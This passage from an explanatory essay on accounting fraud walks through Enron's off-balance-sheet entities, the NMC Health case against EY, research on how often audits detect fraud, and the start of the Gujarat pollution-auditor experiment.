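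The replacement was Chewco, named after the Star Wars character Chewbacca. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, ran it. Enron and Kopper could not find any outside investors, so they put together this financing:

- a $240 million loan from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed;
- a $132 million advance from JEDI itself;
- $11.5 million described as equity, or 3 percent of the total.

Kopper put in about $125,000 of the equity. The other $11.4 million also came from Barclays, through two shell companies. The paperwork allowed Barclays to call the money a loan while Enron called it equity, which Powers and colleagues say was not unusual at the time. But Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security, and JEDI supplied it. That left at most $4.9 million of the equity at risk, or 1.3 percent of Chewco's capital.

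Powers and colleagues could not establish why Enron let this happen. The shortfall was small for a company of Enron's size, and Enron had every reason to close it. But Kopper and a friend had made more than $10 million on their $125,000 investment once Enron bought Chewco out in 2001.

Asking Barclays whether it held any security for its $11.4 million would have revealed the problem, even to an auditor who did not understand the whole structure.

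### How consolidation changed Enron's debt

Suppose an entity has assets of $1,000 million and debts of $700 million, and a company owns half of the remaining $300 million in equity. If the company does not consolidate the entity, lenders reading its balance sheet see a $150 million investment and none of the debt. If it does, they see all $1,000 million of assets and all $700 million of debt, with a separate line for the outside owners' $150 million.

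Enron had to make this change in November 2001, after it and Andersen concluded that Chewco had failed the 3 percent test. JEDI's treatment depended on Chewco's, so Enron consolidated both back to 1997. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the *Form 8-K* (2001) in which Enron announced the restatement.

| End of year | Debt as first reported | Debt of JEDI and Chewco | Restated debt | Increase |
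|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 6,254 | 711 | 6,965 | 11.4% |
| 1998 | 7,357 | 561 | 7,918 | 7.6% |
| 1999 | 8,152 | 685 | 8,837 | 8.4% |
| 2000 | 10,229 | 628 | 10,857 | 6.1% |

Consolidation added $711 million of debt in 1997 but only $447 million of assets, and nearly all of the difference reduced shareholders' equity. One likely reason is that JEDI owned Enron shares, which Enron could not count as an asset once JEDI was part of the group.

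Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron faces Nov. 26 deadline on partnership collateral* reported that the restatement increased Enron's debt by $2.59 billion. That figure is the sum of the increases at four year-ends, so it counts much of the same borrowing several times. The increase never exceeded $711 million at any one date.

This was only a small part of what Enron owed. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, later concluded that Enron should have reported about $22 billion of debt at the end of 2000, more than twice what it did report. Much of the difference came from loans that Enron had booked as energy trades. For example, a bank paid Enron in advance for gas, and a circle of contracts cancelled out the price risk, so Enron simply owed the bank its money back with interest.

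### Profits from forecasts

In 1992, SEC staff allowed Enron to use *mark-to-market* accounting for its gas trading contracts. Under this method, a company records a contract at its current value and counts changes in that value as profit or loss. This works well for shares that trade daily. But a contract to supply electricity in 2018, for example, had no published price, so Enron valued many long contracts with its own forecasts.

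At an interest rate of 8 percent, a 20-year contract expected to earn Enron $10 million a year would be worth about $98 million on the day it was signed, and Enron could record the whole amount that day. If somebody then raised the forecast to $12 million a year, the value would rise to about $118 million, and Enron would report another $20 million of profit without receiving any more cash.

In July 2000, Enron signed a 20-year agreement with the video rental chain Blockbuster to send films over broadband. Enron used a partnership to record about $110 million of profit from the venture. The agreement ended in March 2001 after a small trial. If an auditor had asked Blockbuster whether the contract was genuine, it would truthfully have said yes.

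Booking gains early also exposed Enron to losses when its forecasts were wrong. It marked many of its investments in other companies to market too, so a fall in their value would reduce its profits in the same quarter. Enron's managers wanted to keep the gains without reporting the losses.

### The LJM partnerships and the Raptors

In 1999 Enron's board let Fastow set up and run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did business with Enron. Fastow was responsible for Enron's finances while he earned money from the partnerships it was dealing with. The board knew about this conflict and thought controls would contain it.

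Some of the deals took assets off Enron's books just before a reporting date. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the partnerships. It later bought back five of them, some within months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Like a loan that raises a bank balance over New Year, these sales made the accounts true only briefly.

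Other deals claimed to *hedge* Enron's investments. In a normal hedge, an outside party with enough money agrees to cover any losses in return for a fee. Enron instead used four special purpose entities called the Raptors. The first one, also known as Talon, worked like this:

1. LJM2 invested $30 million in Talon, which provided the outside capital for the 3 percent test.
2. Enron gave Talon its own shares and rights to shares, worth about $537 million on the market. It received a stake in Talon and a $400 million promissory note.
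3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for an option on Enron shares, and Talon passed $41 million on to LJM2. Fastow's partnership had now recovered its investment with a profit, but the $30 million formally remained in Talon.
4. Talon promised to compensate Enron if certain investments fell in value.

If those investments fell by $100 million, Enron recorded both the loss and a $100 million claim on Talon, so its profit stayed the same. But Talon could pay the claim only with Enron's own shares. Enron was insuring itself, and the insurance would fail if the investments and Enron's share price fell together.

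Raptor III was even worse, because it insured Enron against a fall in the shares of the New Power Company, and those shares were almost its only asset.

Both sets of prices fell in late 2000 and early 2001. By the end of March 2001, the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed. Enron moved more than $800 million of rights to its own shares into them, which allowed it to record a loss of only $36.6 million. It closed the Raptors that September and took a pre-tax charge of $710 million.

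Enron reported $1.5 billion of pre-tax earnings for the five quarters from July 2000, excluding that charge. Powers and colleagues calculate that it would have reported $429 million, or 72 percent less, without the income from the Raptors.

External confirmation was of little use against this scheme, because Talon could truthfully have told an auditor that it owed Enron the money. The auditor had to work out what Talon would pay with, and Andersen already knew that because it had helped to design the Raptors.

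### The Nigerian barges

In December 1999 Enron sold a stake in three power-generating barges off Nigeria to the investment bank Merrill Lynch. The price was $28 million, of which Enron lent Merrill $21 million. Enron recorded a profit of about $12 million, which helped it meet its earnings target for the year.

Prosecutors said Fastow had promised Merrill by telephone that Enron would get it out of the investment within six months at a profit. If so, Merrill never took on the risk of owning the barges, and its money was really a loan. LJM2 bought Merrill's stake in June 2000.

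A jury convicted four former Merrill bankers and one former Enron executive in 2004. Two years later an appeals court threw out most of the bankers' convictions, mainly because it rejected the prosecutors' legal theory. The people involved have disputed how firm the promise was, but the reversals did not establish that it was never made.

An auditor who read the contract would have seen an ordinary sale. Asking Merrill about any other promises, written or spoken, might have revealed one, but Merrill's bankers had reason to keep quiet. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of similar promises in three of the LJM sales, though they note that some of the repurchases could have had innocent explanations.

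### What Arthur Andersen knew

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron's records show that it also paid Andersen $5.7 million, on top of the regular audit fees, for advice on the LJM and Chewco deals from 1997 to 2001. Andersen was therefore auditing structures it had been paid to help create.

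Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had withheld a crucial fact about Chewco. Andersen had known in 1997 that $11.4 million came from a large bank and had accepted it as outside capital, but he said nobody had told the firm about the cash that secured it.

This has some support. The 2001 buyout agreement described one payment vaguely as "breakage costs", and Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron chose the phrase because Andersen was less likely to notice it. But Andersen had traced a $16.6 million payment from JEDI to Chewco in 1997, and part of that payment funded the cash security. Powers and colleagues could not tell whether Andersen had learned from the tracing where the money went.

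The defence does not work for the Raptors. Andersen billed about $335,000 for its work on creating them and approved the accounting. In December 2000 its Houston team wrote in a memo that two partners in Chicago had been consulted on a temporary fix, under which the four Raptors guaranteed each other for 45 days. In October 2001 somebody amended the memo to say the partners had advised that the fix was not permissible.

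Andersen also let smaller errors pass. It proposed corrections to Enron's 1997 accounts that would have cut net income by $51 million, nearly half of the $105 million Enron reported that year. Enron refused to make them, and Andersen accepted the refusal on the grounds that the corrections were immaterial. Andersen argued that one-off charges had depressed net income in 1997. But the corrections were still 10 percent of the $515 million that Enron called recurring income, which seems too much to ignore.

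In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They recognized the risks in its accounting, noted that annual fees could reach $100 million and decided to stay. About a week later, the lead partner told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the company's related-party disclosures and would give a clean opinion.

### The shredding and the Supreme Court

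On 12 October 2001, as Enron's problems were about to become public, an Andersen lawyer reminded the Houston office of the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. On 23 October David Duncan, the lead partner on the audit, told his team to follow it. Staff shredded large quantities of Enron papers and deleted emails until 9 November, the day after the SEC subpoenaed the firm.

Prosecutors charged Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a firm in March 2002. A jury found it guilty of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. Its clients had to find other auditors, and researchers later used this forced change to estimate how much fraud normally goes unnoticed.

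The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in May 2005. It held that the judge had let jurors convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong, and without linking the shredding to any particular official proceeding. The decision came too late for Andersen, which by then had almost no staff. The Court ruled on the jury instructions about shredding and not on the quality of the Enron audits, though people sometimes describe the decision as clearing the firm.

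### How the fraud came out

Enron's published accounts mentioned its deals with partnerships that a senior officer ran, but in notes that Powers and colleagues call "obtuse". A determined reader could tell that the partnerships existed but not what they did.

Jonathan Weil of *The Wall Street Journal* wrote in September 2000 that much of the profit at Enron and its rivals came from their own estimates of what long-term contracts were worth. James Chanos, a short seller, read the article and went through Enron's filings. He later told Congress that Enron was earning about 7 percent on its capital, probably less than its cost of capital, and that he could not make sense of the notes on related-party transactions. He began betting against the shares in November 2000. In March 2001 Bethany McLean of *Fortune* asked how Enron made its money and got no clear answer.

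None of them had proof of fraud. Chanos did not need it, because he would profit if the shares were merely overpriced. An auditor who wants to withhold an opinion has to explain why to the client that pays its fees.

People inside the company knew more. Enron's treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, says he complained to its president, Jeffrey Skilling, in March 2000 that he had to negotiate against Fastow, his boss. Skilling recalled the conversation as being about McMahon's pay. McMahon soon moved to another job at Enron, and his successor as treasurer helped to design the Raptors.

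Skilling, by then chief executive, resigned in August 2001. Sherron Watkins, an accountant who worked for Fastow and had spent eight years at Andersen, sent the chairman, Kenneth Lay, an anonymous letter. "I am incredibly nervous that we will implode in a wave of accounting scandals," she wrote. She then identified herself and spent an hour explaining her concerns to Lay.

Lay took her seriously, but Enron gave the inquiry to Vinson & Elkins, a law firm that had worked on the same deals and that Watkins had warned him against using. Enron and the firm agreed that the inquiry would not question Andersen's accounting advice. The lawyers interviewed Watkins, eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners, but no former employees, and concluded that a wider investigation was unnecessary. Although many people call Watkins a whistleblower, the public did not learn about her letter until after Enron's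 bankruptcy.

On 16 October 2001 Enron announced the Raptor losses and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Fastow's partnerships over the next few days, and the board finally asked him how much he had earned from them. The answer was more than $30 million. Press reports also led the board to request a briefing on Chewco, after which Enron's accountants and lawyers reviewed the documents and found the December 1997 papers on the $6.6 million security.

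The restatement followed on 8 November, but doubts about Enron's debt remained. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron, Dynegy confirm talks; Enron restates earnings*, an analyst said that a buyer could not know what Enron's debt would be the next day. On 28 November a rival, Dynegy, abandoned its plan to buy the company, and a downgrade of Enron's credit rating made $3.9 billion of debt payable immediately, according to PBS's *Energy Giant Enron on Verge of Bankruptcy* (2001). The shares fell to 61 cents, and Enron filed for bankruptcy four days later.

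### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to an even larger accounting fraud. The Act applies to companies with securities registered in the United States. Its main changes were these:

- It created the PCAOB to set standards for auditors and inspect their work, which the profession had largely done for itself.
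- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years.
- A committee of independent directors hires and oversees the auditor.
- The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the accounts, and face prison if they knowingly certify false ones.
- Managers must report on the company's internal controls. At larger companies, the auditor must test those controls too.
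- Companies must disclose important arrangements that they keep off the balance sheet.
- Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and employees who report fraud have legal protection from retaliation.

Testing controls might have helped at Enron. Its deals with LJM2 were supposed to have approval sheets, but some had no sheet and others lacked signatures. The sheets came with the boxes for several safeguards already ticked. In at least 13 deals, the people negotiating for Enron reported to Fastow, which the rules prohibited. An auditor could have found all this in Enron's own files without understanding how the Raptors worked.

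The Act left the 3 percent rule to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules. In 2003 the board replaced it for most special purpose entities. A company now had to consolidate such an entity if it would bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected gains. The new rule presumed that outside capital below 10 percent was too little, and an entity with 10 percent or more could still have to be consolidated. This rule would have put Chewco and probably the Raptors on Enron's balance sheet, as long as the auditor knew about the guarantees and side promises that determined who bore the losses.

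### NMC Health's second set of books

NMC Health ran hospitals in the United Arab Emirates. It listed in London in 2012 and joined the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, in 2017. It was worth £8.6 billion at its peak in August 2018, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial markets regulator. EY audited its accounts from 2012 to 2018. Sarbanes-Oxley did not cover NMC, but Britain had also tightened its supervision of auditors after Enron.

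NMC Health understated its debts by as much as $4 billion, according to the FCA's *Primary Markets enforcement outcomes*, and kept two sets of accounting records. This was much cruder than Enron's method. Fastow's team needed lawyers, partnerships and an argument about who owned 3 percent stakes in them, while somebody at NMC could leave a loan out of the records that the auditor saw.

In December 2019 Muddy Waters, an American short seller, published a report questioning NMC's accounts, including its cash and debt. Insurance Journal's *EY Negligently Missed Huge Fraud at Collapsed Hospital Operator* (2025) reports that the shares lost almost a third of their value in a day. NMC kept publishing false information about its debts until February 2020, and went into administration, a British form of insolvency, that April. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) publicly censured it for market abuse.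 The regulator would have imposed a substantial fine, but the creditors' claims left no money to pay one.

### The claim against EY

NMC's administrators, Alvarez & Marsal, sued EY for negligence. When the trial opened at the High Court in London in May 2025, they were claiming around £2 billion plus interest. EY had earned £14 million from the audits, according to the International Accounting Bulletin.

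The claim centered on the general ledger, the record of every transaction a company books. NMC's staff gave EY various excuses for not providing a full download, including that it might crash the system. According to The National (2025), the administrators said that EY "supinely accepted" these excuses and carried on even when it suspected that managers were deliberately blocking access. They argued that threatening to withhold a clean opinion would have ended the fraud quickly.

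EY replied that senior people at NMC had committed the fraud and hidden it from the auditors. Its lawyers wrote that "even a bloodhound" would probably have missed it, let alone a competent watchdog, according to Accounting Today's *EY accused of negligence at £2B trial over NMC Health*. The wording refers to an old English judgment that describes an auditor as "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound".

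The administrators seem to have the better argument, because an auditor who already suspects that managers are lying about a computer system doesn't need unusual skill at detecting deception. But full access to the system would not necessarily have exposed the debts, because a company with two sets of records could have handed over the false set. EY would then have had to compare those records with actual bank payments, which might have included interest on the missing loans.

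The administrators also criticized how EY dealt with NMC's banks. Asking those banks about loans and guarantees might have revealed some of the hidden debt, but EY would have had no reason to write to a bank that did not appear in NMC's records.

Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, had been examining EY's 2018 audit separately. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Watchdog Slammed EY’s NMC Audit in Early Report, Lawyers Say* (2025) quotes NMC's lawyers as saying that the regulator's provisional report found "a complete lack of professional skepticism". The administrators also accused EY of misleading the regulator into thinking it had received the complete transaction data. EY denied this, City AM's *EY accused of missing ‘red flag’ in NMC collapse* reports.

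NMC's administrators dropped their negligence claim against EY on 29 January 2026, before any judge had ruled on it, and the court made no order on damages or costs, according to ION Analytics' *NMC drops GBP 2.4bn English negligence claim against EY*. The administrators' latest report, in May, showed £105.5 million from the settlement of legal claims. EY paid that sum, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Tax's *EY Pays Over £100 Million to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* (2026). EY did not admit liability.

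That is about 5 percent of what the administrators had sought. They also repaid the investors who had funded the litigation £47.9 million, plus a return of £22.2 million, as NDTV Profit's *EY Pays Over 100 Million Pounds to Settle NMC Health Legal Claim* reports. If both sums came out of the settlement, about £35 million was left before the administrators' fees. Claims against NMC's founder, its former chief executive and the Bank of Baroda are on hold while related litigation continues in Abu Dhabi.

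The settlement left important legal questions open. The law firm DAC Beachcroft asks how far a group's auditor may rely on local firms that did much of the work, and how much a court should reduce damages when the client's own managers committed the fraud. It also asks what a warning from EY would have achieved if the people who received it were part of the fraud.

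## How often audits catch fraud, and who catches the rest

In the cases covered so far, the first doubts usually came from journalists, short sellers, employees or a shortage of cash, and rarely from the auditor. But these companies are well known partly because their audits failed, so they can't show how often audits succeed. Larger collections of cases are more useful for that, though they also have selection problems.

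### The fraud examiners' survey

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. All are occupational frauds, in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources.

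External auditors were the first to detect only 2 percent of these frauds, fewer than the 4 percent discovered by accident. Tips exposed 43 percent, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal auditors found 15 percent, and managers found another 13 percent through their reviews.

The figure is low even though 83 percent of the victims had their accounts audited. If the auditors made all their discoveries at those organizations, they still found only about 2.4 percent of the frauds there.

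But this is an unfair measure of how well auditors do their job. About 90 percent of the cases involved theft or misuse of assets, and the median loss across all cases was $104,000. That sum is immaterial at a large company, so the auditor is not looking for it. The median fraud lasted 12 months, and a third came to light within six, often before an annual audit could have reached them.

Financial statement fraud, the category that includes Enron and Satyam, made up 6 percent of cases. It had a median loss of $1 million and lasted a median of 24 months, long enough to get through two annual audits. External auditors seem to find bigger frauds than other people do. In ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method, the median was $334,000 for frauds found by external auditors and $138,000 for those exposed by tips, but the auditor figure comes from only 37 cases.

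Company boards also expect to hear about fraud from insiders. In 2025 the PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs. The chairs' discussions of fraud risk with auditors focused on whistleblower programs and hotlines as key ways to detect fraud, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*.

### Who exposed large American frauds

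Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets. To remove frivolous claims, they dropped suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 cases, nearly all of them allegations that the companies settled out of court.

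The version published in 2010 excludes frauds that a company's own management disclosed. Employees exposed about 17 percent of the rest, the media about 13 percent, and industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines, also about 13 percent. Auditors exposed about 10 percent and the SEC about 7 percent.

Dyck and colleagues found that people were more likely to blow the whistle if they had access to information or could earn a monetary reward. Reputation seemed to matter little, except to journalists working on large cases. Auditors have better access to a company's records than almost any other outsider, so a lack of information is probably not the main reason they expose so few frauds. But an auditor who exposes a client gets no reward and may lose the fee.

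The auditors' share also depends on how detection is defined. In later work, the same researchers also counted a fraud as auditor-detected if the auditor had qualified its opinion and the company or an analyst then revealed the problem. In an average year, 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, and 0.8 percent were committing one that was auditor-detected by this definition, which would put the auditors' share at about a quarter. Wirecard could be counted either way, because a whistleblower and the press raised the allegations but the company collapsed when EY refused to sign its accounts.

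### Estimating the frauds that nobody found

Frauds that stay hidden appear in neither collection. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many there are. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. Their new auditors had good reason to look for inherited problems, while journalists and short sellers were looking for other frauds like Enron's.

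The estimate rests on a simple identity:

share of companies committing fraud = share caught committing fraud ÷ probability that a fraud is caught.

The share caught is public. To estimate the probability of getting caught, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They took frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003.
2. They calculated how many companies were caught among 353 former Andersen clients and among 2,404 other large companies.
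3. They assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups.
4. They assumed that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients.
5. They divided the rate among the other companies by the rate among the former Andersen clients.

One measure of misreporting is the restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already issued. The published figures imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 percent) had to restate for something worse than a clerical error, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9 percent). If the two groups had misreported equally often, and the extra scrutiny of former Andersen clients found every case, normal scrutiny caught 34 percent of cases (4.9 divided by 14.4).

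The researchers repeated the analysis with three other measures of misconduct. They also checked whether the results depended on any one industry. Leaving out communications and transport companies changed the auditor-detected figure the most.

| Measure | Cases found | Estimated share detected in normal times | Same, without communications and transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds that auditors helped to expose | 21 | 29% | 59% |
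| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% | 36% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% | 52% |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 59 | 52% | 66% |

Dyck and colleagues based their best estimate on the first two measures, because a new auditor is most likely to uncover that kind of misconduct. These give a detection probability of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. Since 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light, this detection probability implies that about 10 percent were committing one in an average year, with an interval of 7 to 14 percent. A draft of the paper from a decade earlier put the figure at 14.5 percent, according to the abstract in Finance Professor Blog's *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* (2013).

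The 33 percent is the chance that anyone, including auditors, exposes a fraud. If auditors helped to expose at most a quarter of the frauds that came out, that is fewer than one in ten of all frauds at these companies.

### How far to trust the one-third

Errors in the two assumptions would push the estimate in different directions. If the extra scrutiny at former Andersen clients found only 80 percent of the fraud there, the normal chance of detection was about 27 percent, not 33, and there was more hidden fraud than the paper estimates. The researchers therefore describe their figure for undetected fraud as a lower bound.

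But that holds only if Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other companies. If fraud was one and a half times as common among them, the estimated normal chance of detection rises to 50 percent, and the estimated share of companies committing fraud falls to about 7 percent.

There is decent evidence that Andersen's clients were typical. From 1998 to 2000, about 1.9 percent of them committed a fraud that auditors later helped to expose, compared with 2.0 percent of other companies. This comparison includes only frauds that came out. Two statistical models that score published accounts for signs of manipulation avoid this problem, and Andersen's clients scored no worse on those either. A repeat of the main test for 2004 to 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, found no significant difference between the groups.

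The small number of cases makes me less confident in the 29 percent estimate. Auditors detected 21 frauds, 7 among former Andersen clients and 14 among other companies. If they had detected only 5 in the first group, the estimate would be 41 percent. Excluding communications and transport companies raises it from 29 to 59 percent, perhaps because Andersen had audited several telecoms companies with accounting scandals, including WorldCom.

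The one-third estimate therefore depends heavily on restatements, for which the results barely change when any one industry is left out. But a restatement is not necessarily a fraud. A new auditor can blame old mistakes on its predecessor, so it has a reason to insist on corrections that the old auditor would not have required. The method treats all the extra restatements as misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

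Other methods give roughly similar results. Dyck and colleagues cite a survey in which chief financial officers thought 18 percent of companies misrepresented their performance, and models that put fraud or manipulation at 10 to 18 percent. One much higher estimate suggests that 73 percent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6 percent of the manipulation is discovered. However, this estimate covers much milder behavior than inventing a bank balance.

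People who work with listed companies also suspect that much fraud goes unnoticed. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies* (2025), respondents reported known fraud losses of just over 1 percent of revenue but thought a typical company lost 2.5 percent, including undetected fraud. Their guesses ranged from 2 percent among directors to 4 percent among outside auditors, consultants and regulators.

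Securities fraud is a broad category, so these figures don't mean that a tenth of large companies overstate their assets as badly as Wirecard did. In 35 percent of the cases in the original sample, the company had failed to tell investors about some other breach of the law. The auction house Sotheby's, for instance, was fixing prices with its rival Christie's. An auditor who confirmed every bank balance at Sotheby's would have found no errors.

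### What a deficient audit is

Regulators also measure audit quality directly. Each year PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits, and Part I.A of their report on each firm lists the audits in which the inspectors concluded that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

The PCAOB found problems in 8 percent of the audits it inspected at the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2023. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives rates of 5 percent for Deloitte and EY, 9 percent for PwC and 13 percent for KPMG. The rates were much higher at the next two firms, at 34 percent for BDO and 33 percent for Grant Thornton. *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 39 percent of the audits it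 inspected in 2024 across firms of every size.

These rates measure the share of audits that were deficient, not the share that got the accounts wrong. In its report on Deloitte, PCAOB (2026) warns that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts are materially misstated, except where the audit opinion itself was incorrect. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor fails to test a company's revenue properly, even if the reported revenue is right.

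An audit can also miss fraud and still pass inspection, because inspectors mainly review the auditor's files and do not repeat the audit. If a bribed bank official sent a false confirmation directly to the auditor, the file could look excellent. The PCAOB's rate therefore measures how often auditors skipped work they should have done, and it can't be converted into a chance of catching fraud.

The rates do not describe the average audit either, because inspectors pick risky companies and difficult parts of the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, says in its *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that results may not be comparable between firms or years. Auditors have an interest in making that point, but it applies equally to this year's good results.

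The inspection results are also suspiciously good. EY had 18 deficient audits out of 64 in 2024 and three out of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) calculates that the four largest firms' overall improvement had a 1 in 14,000 chance of arising from random variation. It concludes that either the firms changed how they audit, or the PCAOB changed how it inspects or how strict it wants to be.

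The PCAOB got new leaders in 2025. Enforcement actions against auditors by the PCAOB and the SEC fell by a third that year, from 58 to 39, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026), so inspections may also have become more lenient. But the rate of problems found in PCAOB inspections had already fallen in 2024, before the leadership changed. Canada's separate regulator has also reported improvement, finding significant problems in 23 percent of the files it inspected in 2025, down from 34 percent in 2023 (CPAB, 2026). Nearly all of that drop came in 2024, though, so the Canadian figures offer little support for a sudden improvement in 2025.

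### Frauds that never reach the record

Auditors can reasonably object that all the detection figures tend to miss false balances that auditors find and make companies correct before the accounts come out, because shareholders then have nothing to sue over and newspapers usually have nothing to report. The corrections that Andersen proposed to Enron's 1997 accounts became public only because Enron refused them and later collapsed.

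For example, suppose the managers of 1,000 companies are tempted to falsify their accounts. Fear of the audit stops 800 of them. Auditors catch another 100 before publication and make them correct the figures. The last 100 publish false accounts, and auditors expose three of the 33 frauds that eventually come to light. Researchers would find that auditors had exposed 9 percent of known frauds, although audits had prevented or corrected 900 of the 1,000 potential frauds.

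Now suppose that only 100 managers were ever tempted, and that the audit deterred and corrected none of them. If 33 of their frauds become public and auditors expose three of those, the public record is the same. A list of known frauds therefore can't show whether audits prevent nearly all fraud or almost none.

The fraud examiners' survey has other gaps. It includes only frauds that somebody noticed and asked a certified examiner to investigate, so a company that quietly dismisses a thief is unlikely to appear. Of the cases with a known region, 43 percent come from the United States and Canada. ACFE acknowledges that its data do not represent all occupational fraud.

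### Whether audits deter fraud

Auditors often respond that their main contribution is deterring fraud, so counting the frauds they expose misses most of what they do. This is plausible, because a manager who knows that the auditor will write to the bank has to forge a reply or recruit an accomplice, and many would-be cheats will decide it isn't worth the risk.

The evidence that audits limit fraud is thin, however. In the ACFE survey, victims with audited accounts had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without, and the frauds against them lasted a median of 12 months instead of 15. But audited organizations differ in other ways, including size. Among victims with at least 100 employees, 91 percent had an audit, compared with 51 percent of smaller ones.

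All 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey were associated with lower losses. Losses were 50 percent lower at organizations with a written code of conduct, but only 33 percent lower at those with an external audit. A code of conduct does not check anything, so it seems more likely that well-run organizations tend to have one and also to lose less money. Surprise audits were associated with losses about 50 percent lower and frauds half as long, which fits the experience at Phar-Mor, but well-run organizations may also be more likely to use them.

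More fundamentally, the survey can't show how many frauds audits deterred, because every organization in it suffered a fraud. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare how often fraud occurs at similar organizations with and without audits. This is hard to do for listed companies, because the law requires all of them to be audited.

The Andersen study does not measure deterrence, because it deliberately looks at frauds that began before the extra scrutiny, when managers could not have known it was coming. Dyck and colleagues do estimate what deterrence would be worth. They put the annual cost of complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at $19.9 billion in 2004, and calculate that shareholders would have saved about $25 billion a year if the Act had reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10 percent to 9 percent. They do not claim that it did.

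Auditors may be right that they prevent far more fraud than they expose, but nobody has shown it with these data. The deterrent effect probably varies with how much managers know about the audit. Satyam's managers handled the bank confirmations themselves, so the audit can't have deterred them much.

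## What experiments and models show about choosing and paying the inspector

Companies usually choose or propose their own auditors and always pay them. Enron paid Andersen more than $50 million in 2000. We can't tell from the case records whether Andersen would have been stricter if somebody else had paid it. Finding out would take an experiment in which some inspected parties keep hiring their own auditors and others, picked at random, have auditors assigned to them. Economists ran one in the Indian state of Gujarat, with auditors who measured factory pollution.

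### How Gujarat's plants hired their auditors

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with Gujarat's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, the state had required its most polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the study hired and paid a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the waste water and boiler smoke, and send its readings to the regulator.

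The rules looked strict. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false readings, and it could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800) at a typical textile plant, and plants reported paying 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees would buy a report. At those prices, auditors must often have skipped the measurements.

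The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 under the old system and put the other 233 under a reform with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that firm.
- **Central pay.** A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
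- **Re-measurement.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
- **Bonuses for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

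Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took surprise readings at plants still under the old system. The researchers could then compare the readings from both groups of auditors with independent measurements of the same pollutant at the same spot.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

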